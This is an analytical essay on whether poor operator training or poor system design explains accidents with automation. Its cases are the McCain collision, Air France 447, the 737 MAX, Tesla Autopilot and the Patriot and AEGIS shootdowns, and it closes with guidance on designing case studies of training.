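Investigators have found gaps in operators' knowledge behind several well-known accidents with automated systems, but in each case the system's design or its management had also failed. Better training would probably have prevented the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew misunderstood an emergency button, and it might have saved Air France flight 447. Training would have been a poor substitute for a safer design in the Boeing 737 MAX, and a lack of knowledge may not have been the main problem in the Tesla crashes. These are judgements about single events, and accident reports can't show how much poor training raises the risk because they leave out equally untrained operators who had no accident.

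### The USS John S. McCain

The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) give a timeline, to the second, of events aboard the McCain on 21 August 2017. Before dawn, the ship was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. At about 5:19, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed, so he ordered a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. As the sailors made the change, the steering also moved to the lee helm, and nobody noticed.

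The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current. The transfer centred the rudder, the ship drifted left, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the controls for the two propeller shafts were no longer linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one. The right-hand propeller pushed the ship further towards the tanker for more than a minute. The two ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the transfer, and ten sailors died.

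The steering had worked throughout. According to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing an override button on the bridge when they first thought they had lost steering. The button gives control to the station where someone presses it. Miller, Rose and colleagues report for the news organisation ProPublica that many of the crew believed it sent control to a backup station at the stern. Sailors pressed it in both places, and within half a minute control went to the stern, back to the bridge and to the stern again.

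The people responsible for teaching the crew did not understand the system either. The chief petty officer in charge of the training had received at most an hour of instruction. Some sailors were on loan from a cruiser with different controls, and he cleared them without proper training because the McCain was busy and needed them at work. According to the Navy, the most senior officer responsible for the training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between stations. The crew could not have looked up the steps, because the written procedures on the bridge did not describe them.

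Several other things had gone wrong. On the screens, only a small box of green text showed which station controlled the steering, and the NTSB found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. The crew were short of sleep. The captain had delayed calling up a larger, more specialised team for the strait, partly to give his sailors an extra hour of rest. The Navy thinks a collision would have been unlikely if he had called up that team in time.

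The captain had also put the system in a backup mode that he trusted more. The system had raised more than 60 steering alerts that month, mostly false alarms. In normal mode, both stations must confirm a transfer of steering, but in backup mode one station can take control alone. His decision resembles algorithm aversion, because he turned off automation that would have protected the ship, but his distrust was reasonable after months of false alarms. He apparently did not know which safeguard he was giving up, and the Navy had not made that clear to its crews.

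Training could have helped more here than in the other cases. An instructor could have explained the button in a few minutes, and one drill would have exposed the misunderstanding. Keeping the two-person confirmation would probably have prevented the first error.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

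The pilots did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the emergency procedure for it, which would have given them safe pitch and thrust settings. They also had not practiced flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the margin between normal flight and the stall warning is very small. They had practiced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. Training for unreliable airspeed also followed a known script, and could involve conflicting readings without any of the alarms that went off on the real flight.

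Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but the BEA took the steep climb as a likely sign that the pilots had not fully absorbed this material. The case shows the difference between training and competence, because nobody had tested whether the pilots could apply the theory within a minute of a surprise.

The cockpit displays and warnings made the problem harder to diagnose than necessary. The flight computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent and had rejected them, but did not display a message to tell the crew. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and the list changed quickly. The flight director's guidance disappeared and reappeared several times, and may have influenced the co-pilot's actions. The stall warning also stopped and restarted, which confused the captain when he returned from his rest break.

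To judge whether another crew would have responded in the same way, the BEA compared 17 similar events on other flights. It found that those crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. It concluded that other crews might well repeat the failure to react to the first warning, so the weakness was not limited to these three pilots. The airline pilots who followed a false airspeed reading in the 747 simulator tests are some further evidence of this.

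The BEA thought a practical understanding of high-altitude flight could have helped the pilots considerably, because they might have seen the danger and begun to descend. But they had very little time. The aircraft left its safe range within the first minute, and two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, only an exceptionally determined crew that clearly understood the situation might have recovered it. The BEA also doubted that simulators could reproduce the shock or the full variety of such failures. Better training might have saved the flight, but a message stating that the airspeed was unreliable would have been more dependable.

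### Airbus, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Flight 447 was an Airbus, and Airbus and Boeing give pilots different amounts of authority. In their 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues call Airbus's limits "hard", meaning the computers reject commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range. Boeing's "soft" limits warn pilots, who can override them. Both manufacturers have very good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues argue that either approach can work if the company applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

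The two approaches seem to need different training. An Airbus pilot has to know what changes when the hard limits disappear, as they did on flight 447 when the computers rejected the airspeeds. A pilot may lose those limits once in a career or never. A Boeing pilot has the final say over the aircraft and so has to know about every system that can move the controls.

Boeing added such a system to the 737 MAX without telling pilots. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down to prevent a stall and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigation that the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died. Less than five months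 later, a similar malfunction brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Lion Air pilots had no chance to learn about MCAS. According to Indonesian investigators quoted in The Phnom Penh Post, the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may have broken one of Boeing's own principles, to design for what pilots already know from training and experience. The omission was more than a training department's oversight. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has one section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS" and another on how the system affected pilot training for the new model.

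Missing information was only part of the problem. Maintenance staff had failed to notice that the sensor was wrongly calibrated, even though the aircraft had also been hard to control on its previous flight. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

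Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond correctly. The NTSB examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told reporters that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the regulator expected, and that they had faced several alarms at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB counted three flights with the malfunction, one of which landed safely. The pilots responded differently on each flight, and never as Boeing had assumed.

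Telling the Lion Air pilots about MCAS would surely have improved their chances. But Boeing sent airlines guidance on the fault after that crash, so the Ethiopian Airlines pilots had some warning, and their aircraft still crashed. Simulator practice with the fault and all its alarms would presumably have helped more than a bulletin. Even so, a company that lets one faulty sensor push an airliner's nose down soon after takeoff is relying on two surprised pilots to correct the problem within minutes. A design that compared two sensors would have depended much less on the pilots' response.

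### Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers of partially automated cars have far less training than pilots or sailors, because the law does not require any. They often get the automation by buying a newer car or accepting a software update that comes with written notes. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who learned only by using such systems began to misuse or misunderstand them after a few encounters.

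By 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had examined nearly a thousand Tesla crashes and opened more than 40 investigations into accidents in which drivers had reportedly been using Autopilot features. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. NHTSA also said Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged.

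In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update aimed at keeping drivers attentive while using Autosteer, its steering feature. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer, and suspended its use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It included no training or test. Reading the text summary was optional, and videos posted by owners suggest that it was easy to ignore. Drivers could also opt out of some of the safety features. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation that covered the update.

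In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot and had been looking for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

Better instruction would help drivers who believe the car can drive itself, a belief that a name like "Full Self-Driving" encourages, but it would do less for those who already know it can't. When Tesla's then president admitted to missing exits under Autopilot, he added that this was "not a recommended use", and the driver in the 2016 crash had ignored repeated alerts. Neither man seems to have simply lacked information. It is also much less realistic to require simulator practice of millions of drivers than of airline crews. Designing cars to detect inattention and respond to it effectively is probably more promising than training,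 although the 2024 investigation shows that the regulator was not yet satisfied with Tesla's attempt.

### Training or design?

Blaming an accident on training can protect the people who designed, bought or managed the system. Miller and colleagues make this argument about the McCain. The Navy charged the chief petty officer with dereliction of duty, partly for not understanding the steering system well enough to teach it. Meanwhile, its investigators were finding that the Navy had not clearly told crews about the system's known weaknesses. The captain faced a homicide charge until he pleaded guilty to dereliction. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the system.

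A wider Navy review was more critical of the technology, saying that designers tend to add automation to save money without considering how it affects operators who are used to older equipment. The new steering system was supposed to let as few as three people run the bridge. If an organisation saves money partly by employing fewer people, and then spends too little on training those who remain, the poor training results from the decision to buy the system as well as from how the operators are taught.

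In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause and described the insufficient training as its result. This seems right, because it acknowledges the training failure but attributes it to the organisation that could have corrected it. Reviewers of the Patriot missile system's friendly-fire shootdowns likewise faulted the displays and software as well as the training.

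The BEA provides a useful way to judge whether a design demands too much. It says that a crew has a good chance of handling a sudden fault under the following conditions:

- The signs are strong enough to interrupt what the crew are doing.
- The signs are credible and relevant.
- The crew can quickly identify what the signs mean.
- The crew have rehearsed the first actions until they are automatic.
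- Nothing else on display suggests a different action.

Only the rehearsal depends entirely on training. The BEA says that when a system doesn't supply the information needed for a diagnosis, specific training must make up for it. A finding of inadequate training may therefore mean that the training failed to compensate for a bad display. On the McCain, the key sign was a line of small green text on a dark bridge. The crew of flight 447 had to infer the fault from a list of its consequences, and the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they had never heard of.

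However, operators have to work with the equipment they have. After the collision, the Navy planned to take seven years to fit physical throttles and simpler screens to its destroyers, including 32 ships already in service. Crews who went to sea in the meantime needed to know what the red button did, and only training could reach all the ships quickly. The Navy sent every destroyer new instructions in the months after the accident and later required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

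The McCain's backup mode lets one station take control of the steering without another's consent. This is hazardous, but it serves a purpose, since sailors elsewhere in the ship may need to take over if an attack destroys the bridge. Removing the feature would make the ship safer in the Singapore Strait but more vulnerable in battle. The NTSB instead recommended using the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, according to Naval Technology. That is a sensible compromise, but it still depends on sailors knowing when to switch modes and what changes when they do.

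Even a better design needs some training. The NTSB favoured mechanical throttles because a sailor can see and feel whether the two throttles are moving together, which would have made the McCain's mismatch much easier to notice. The Navy has still held training sessions on the new throttles. DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* describes one for sailors from the USS Fitzgerald. An organisation that discovers a dangerous feature should immediately teach its operators about it and start changing the design, because completing the training first can make the design change seem less urgent.

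### Hindsight

Investigators know how the accident ended, which affects how they see the decisions that led to it. Someone reading the McCain's logs knows that the steering was working and that control was at the next station, so the right button looks obvious. But the crew had seen dozens of steering alerts that month and had good reason to think the system had finally failed. Hindsight can also distort findings about design. A small label looks like a serious flaw once someone has missed it, but any bridge or cockpit has many small labels that have never caused an accident.

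Investigators of the same accident can also emphasise different causes. The Navy listed the sailors' insufficient proficiency among the main causes, while the NTSB put poor oversight by the Navy first. Singapore's investigators thought the tanker crew's actions had been "insufficient to avoid" the collision, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, but the NTSB judged that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time. All three agreed that training on the McCain was inadequate or may have contributed, so that finding is fairly secure, though they did not measure how much it contributed.

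### The crews that had no accident

Investigators might examine ten accidents and find that eight of the crews had not been trained on the system involved. To measure the effect of training, they would also need to know how many trained and untrained crews avoided accidents.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained crews | 8 | Unknown |
| Trained crews | 2 | Unknown |

The ten accidents alone don't show that training makes an accident four times less likely, because the accident rate depends on how many trained and untrained crews there are. With different numbers of crews, the same ten accidents could imply a very different effect.

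| All untrained crews | All trained crews | Accident rate, untrained | Accident rate, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 800 | 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 900 | 100 | 0.9% | 2% |

In the first row, untrained crews are 16 times as likely to have an accident. In the second, training makes no difference, and in the third, trained crews do worse. In general:

Relative risk without training = (untrained accidents ÷ trained accidents) × (trained crews ÷ untrained crews)

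The first ratio, 4 here, comes from accident reports. The second has to come from another source, such as training records for the whole fleet.

Such records would not have helped much in three of the four cases, because almost nobody had the relevant training. Airline pilots generally did not fly by hand at high altitude, Boeing had not told any airline crews about MCAS before the first crash, and Tesla drivers did not have to take a course. When no operators are trained, every accident involves an untrained operator, whether or not training would help.

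These gaps in knowledge were dangerous, but most of the crews who had them avoided an accident. The 17 crews whose experiences the BEA studied survived, although few had used the correct procedure. Some had dealt with the aircraft's pitch and thrust before doing anything else, which may have mattered more than finding the right checklist. The Lion Air aircraft also had control problems on the flight before the crash but landed safely, although its pilots presumably knew no more about MCAS than the next crew. Miller and colleagues report that dozens of other destroyers had bridge instructions with the same omissions as the McCain's, and that the steering system had operated for years without a major incident.

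Even with complete figures, the effect of training would be hard to isolate, because poor training tends to occur alongside other weaknesses. Two months before the McCain's accident, the Fitzgerald, a destroyer from the same fleet, hit a cargo ship, and seven sailors died. The Fitzgerald did not have the new steering system. Miller and colleagues say that the Navy's leaders had let ships sail without enough time for training or repairs, and word had spread that some of the Fitzgerald's sailors were working 100-hour weeks. If the worst-trained crews are also the most tired and have the worst-maintained ships, a simple comparison will overstate the harm done by poor training.

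## What does the comparison of Patriot and AEGIS crews show?

The comparison shows that two services can train and staff crews very differently for similar automation, but not how much the difference affected safety. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar, guide interceptor missiles towards them and can fire without a human command. In 2003, Patriot crews whom the Army had taught to trust the system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In 1988, an AEGIS crew misread correct data and shot down an airliner, killing 290. The errors look opposite, but differences in training and staffing may not explain them, because the missions also differed and in 2024 an AEGIS crew made a mistake that looks much more like the Patriot crews'.

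### Similar modes

In a 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compare what Patriot and AEGIS can do. A track is an object the radar is following. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically.

| What the system does | Patriot | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the operator | Manual identification | Manual identification |
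| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Separate settings for querying IFF, labelling tracks and removing false ones |
| Picks out threats but leaves firing to the operator | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless the operator stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

The two systems differ slightly more than the table suggests. An AEGIS crew can switch on the identification settings one at a time, whereas Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, and he led the Army's work on crew performance after the 2003 shootdowns.

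### Army and Navy practice

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles left Patriot crews too little time to engage manually, so they used the automatic mode. The Army was pleased enough with the results to keep relying on it. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

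Hawley says that after 1991 the Army also cut the training and experience of its crews. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". This skill decay seems to have come at least as much from narrow training as from automation. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills". Crews qualified by performing set routines well and had little practice at judging whether the system had classified a track correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

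The Navy gave AEGIS crews a larger part in identifying tracks than Patriot crews had. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors on an AEGIS ship help identify a track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that doesn't reply.

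Kahn and colleagues cite this manual as evidence that the Navy taught sailors to be sceptical, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The same passage says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". That rule would not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The manual also appeared three years after the AEGIS crew shot down the airliner, so it can't show what that crew had learned. The Navy may have included the warning because of the accident.

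### The 2003 shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both people aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew thought they were defending themselves. Tests had shown that Patriot could make this mistake, but the Army had not taught crews about it. Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, while a British inquiry put the time at about a minute.

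Accounts differ on how much the Patriot crews decided for themselves. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time of the Tornado shootdown. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Confirming the engagement would be a straightforward commission error, while in automatic mode the crew's mistake would be letting the system fire.

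Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, thinking it belonged to the enemy. Nobody was hurt. By then, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode.

This precaution contributed to the next shootdown, about a week later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries, told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was available. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Hawley says the director either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure.

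This is the best evidence in the comparison that operator knowledge matters. The Army had tried to give crews more control, but at least one crew member didn't know, or couldn't recall, how the new arrangement worked. An instructor could have demonstrated the problem in one drill, as with the McCain's override button.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, stopped the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they didn't fire at anything else either. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask for permission before engaging a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more missiles came.

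### Eighteen per cent or one in 20,500

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two (18%) were wrongly directed at friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown for every 20,500 flights.

Both figures are correct, and together they explain much of the problem. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a system that very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can be wrong in a large share of its engagements. Brain-scan software raises many false alarms for the same reason. The Defense Science Board said that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system with operators trained to trust its software, but that such a system was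 poorly suited to this war.

The board also found that the IFF equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Better training could have taught crews about both weaknesses, but it couldn't have supplied the missing information.

Patriot also did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. None of them caused damage or casualties. If training had made crews more reluctant to fire, some of those missiles might have gotten through.

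### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 appeared on its radar. About four minutes later, the captain decided to fire. AEGIS had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

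Kahn and colleagues present this as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm, which would make it a form of algorithm aversion. But nobody has shown that the crew saw the correct altitude and refused to believe it, and they may never have registered it.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes two ways this could have happened. One is that the crew mistook the aircraft's decreasing distance for its altitude. The other is that AEGIS changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, to match the number another ship was using, and then gave 4474 to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked for an update on 4474 would then have received accurate data about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

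If the second explanation is right, the crew relied too much on the computer, because they trusted that the number still referred to the same aircraft. The accident would then be closer to automation bias than to distrust of automation. The Vincennes case shows that people in charge of a decision can misunderstand correct data, but not that scepticism about automation caused the misunderstanding.

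### What the organisational argument can support

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can use the same technology very differently, and that their choices of doctrine, training, staffing and certification can build in a bias towards the system or towards the human. The Army and the Navy clearly did use the technology differently. It is plausible that their choices built in such a bias, but the two services differed in too many ways for the comparison to establish this.

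| | Patriot crews in 2003 | The Vincennes in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task that day | Defence against ballistic missiles | Fighting boats while watching for aircraft |
| Time to decide | Under 10 seconds to about a minute for the Tornado | About 4 minutes |
| People making the decision | Usually two in a van, under a battalion headquarters | Captain and a larger team |
| Usual control | Automatic | Human |
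| Error | Acted on a wrong classification | Misread correct data |

Any of the first four rows could help to explain the last. The Army had a good reason to prefer automatic engagement, because a crew facing a ballistic missile may not have time for anything else. That shortage of time could have produced both the doctrine and the errors. Even if the cause was organisational, the crews differed in doctrine, staffing and training all at once, so the accidents can't show which of these an employer should change. The West Point experiment has a similar weakness.

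The number of accidents is also very small. If the Patriot interference had not occurred, or the airliner had left half an hour later, one side of the comparison would look quite different. These sources do not give the number of times AEGIS crews identified aircraft correctly under similar pressure, so there is no AEGIS figure to compare with Patriot's 18%.

The Army's history is in some ways a better comparison, because the service and the basic system stayed the same. The Army first discouraged automatic mode, then adopted it, and 12 years after the first Gulf War its crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Hawley had warned about this reliance on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, which makes the explanation more convincing than one devised afterwards. But the main threat, the software and the crews' experience also changed, and there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft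 as early as 1991.

### A second AEGIS shootdown

In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, the AEGIS cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Both of the jet's crew members ejected safely. The Gettysburg also fired at a second jet, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

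This resembles the Patriot shootdowns more than the Vincennes, because a crew defending against missiles mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. A message that it had failed that night would have helped them much more than a general warning, like the one in the 1991 manual, that such equipment can fail.

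Having several qualified people on duty didn't prevent the mistake either. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge the decision firmly enough, and too little training with the rest of the carrier group. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

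These findings support the general claim that organisation affects how people use automation, but they are evidence against the simpler claim that the Army's approach leads to one kind of error and the Navy's to another. The Navy also spent over $55 million correcting faults in the AEGIS software after the incident, and found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, so we can't use this accident to separate the effects of poor training from those of poor software.

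### Ding's rival explanation

Ding argues that the problems began with how the military bought and developed the software. The usual method was the "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end. By then, it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. Operators may receive a confusing display, and developers may not learn how crews will use the system.

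In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The system's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Telling the crews to restart it regularly might have prevented the deaths.

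For AEGIS, Ding relies partly on Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in combat on ships with earlier versions of the system. Jaffe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. RCA did not add this, so sailors had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Jaffe says the Navy discussed the software requirements with the developers in a single meeting of a few hours. His point about the display is strong in the Vincennes case, because the crew was wrong about whether the aircraft was climbing, although the indicator wouldn't have helped a sailor who had selected the wrong aircraft.

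The argument is less convincing for Patriot. Ding thinks that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. That may be right for the Tornado, but in the F/A-18 shootdown the director only needed to know what would happen when the launchers came off standby. That missing knowledge mattered even though better software could also have prevented the accident, for example by requiring confirmation before firing.

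The two explanations also apply to somewhat different questions. Developers used the waterfall model for both systems, so it may explain why both had accidents, but not why the accidents differed. The model was also the usual method for developing military software, including software that never contributed to an accident. Ding contrasts the two systems with the flight-planning software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed problems within 12 hours when the number of flights overloaded it. But this was a single operation, and the software didn't have to identify targets, so it is weak evidence of how crews would use a better-designed weapon.

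The two accounts rest partly on the same evidence, reports in which Hawley criticises both the training and the development process. Hawley traces the crews' failings to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before, which seems more accurate than blaming one group.

### Evidence that could separate them

A simulator experiment could separate the effects of training and software. Researchers would randomly assign Patriot crews to the existing display or to one designed with operators. Within each group, half the crews would do drills and half would practise with ambiguous tracks. If Ding is right, the new display should prevent most of the errors, and extra practice with the old one should help little. If training matters more, the crews that practised with ambiguous tracks should do better on either display. The effects of training and software may also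 depend on each other, because teaching a crew to question a classification helps little if the display shows no further information. The researchers would need to count both the missiles that crews let through and the friendly aircraft they engaged.

Staffing and doctrine would need their own comparisons. Other countries' Patriot crews could provide one, because they use similar equipment under different training and rules. Four coalition nations deployed 22 Patriot units alongside up to 40 American ones in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, but only the American units seem to have fired, so that war can't be used to compare firing decisions. Records of exercises would be more useful, since crews face many more ambiguous tracks in exercises than in combat.

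### What the Army changed

In effect, the Army moved towards the Navy's approach. It added a larger command post to the battalion, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an AEGIS cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should make engagement decisions. It also replaced the launcher-standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Because the Army changed the software, the staffing and the training, its reforms are hard to evaluate separately.

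In 2005 and 2006, a unit prepared for a test of the new software and command post. Hawley reports that the crews completed the training events but did not reach the required performance, and that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. This suggests that new software and a larger team are not enough without competent operators, though faults in the new software may have contributed to the poor results.

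Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school then tried a different kind of training, with expert instructors and deliberate practice (repeated work on difficult tasks, with feedback). In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes the results as positive but gives no error rates. Army units could afterwards acquire the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts.

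The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, said in its fiscal year 2013 report that Patriot training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements, as it had been in the two previous tests. The Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators shortly before the latest test, so the crews may have been weaker than usual. But a unit would have the same problem in wartime if it lost its experienced operators whenever another unit deployed.

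By 2017, Hawley reported some progress. Trainees practised with incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But the courses were not much longer than before, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script in ways operators had not trained for. The Berlin students had the same difficulty with a failure they had not practised. None of these reports gives comparable error rates over time, so it is unclear whether Patriot crews became less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

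## How should a case study of operator training be designed?

A researcher should choose organisations by how they train their operators, regardless of whether the organisations have had an accident, and then trace the training's effects on decisions where the right answer is known. A close study of two organisations can show how a course changed people's work, but not that the course caused a difference in the errors operators caught, because two organisations always differ in other ways. Adding sites, or measuring the same sites before and after the training, makes the cause much clearer.

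### Case studies and experiments

*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) defines a case study as the intensive analysis of one or a few units to understand a larger class of similar units. The main weakness of a case study of training is that the researcher seldom controls who gets trained. In the AutoCAMS experiments, researchers decided which participants would see the aid fail early on, so the failure probably explains why those participants later made fewer errors. In a hospital, managers have usually already decided who attends the course, and they may have sent the keenest staff or the weakest.

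Experimenters make sure that everyone receives the training as planned, but employers often don't. A laboratory study of steering controls would not have revealed that the McCain's chief petty officer had cleared borrowed sailors without proper training. Fieldwork can also reveal influences that nobody thought to measure, and it can continue for months, whereas most of the experiments on training lasted a few hours. A case study is therefore better for finding out whether an organisation delivers the training and whether its effect lasts in ordinary work, although an experiment is better for testing whether a kind of training can work at all.

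### The question and the unit

A case study needs a narrower question than "Does training work?" A researcher could ask whether radiologists who practised with planted errors catch more of a particular tool's errors six months later, and whether they also reject more of its correct results. That question specifies whom to test, on what and when. Other questions suit a study of a single organisation, such as how a crew came to qualify on controls that it didn't understand.

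Fieldwork often changes the research question. Seawright and Gerring consider this normal, but warn that cases chosen for an open-ended search may be unsuitable for testing the idea it produces. For example, a researcher might notice at one hospital that radiologists who teach students catch more errors. Those same observations can't also confirm the idea, so the researcher should say where it came from and test it somewhere else.

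The unit of study, whether an organisation, a team or an individual operator, should match the level at which someone decides who gets the training. If managers choose one course for the whole hospital, the hospital is the unit, and testing 40 of its radiologists does not provide 40 independent tests of the course. If they train some teams but not others, the team is the unit. The researcher will still need evidence from other levels, because catch rates come from individuals, while a failure to challenge a colleague's decision, as on the Gettysburg, can be seen only in a team.

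### Choosing what to compare

A very small random sample of hospitals can easily be unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw random samples from a population in which a variable ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. The sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009 with 1,000 cases per sample and about 0.128 with five, so roughly a third of the five-case samples would have missed the true average by more than an eighth of the scale. Seawright and Gerring therefore recommend choosing cases deliberately. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in simulations that selection rules differ greatly in how reliably they lead to valid conclusions about causes.

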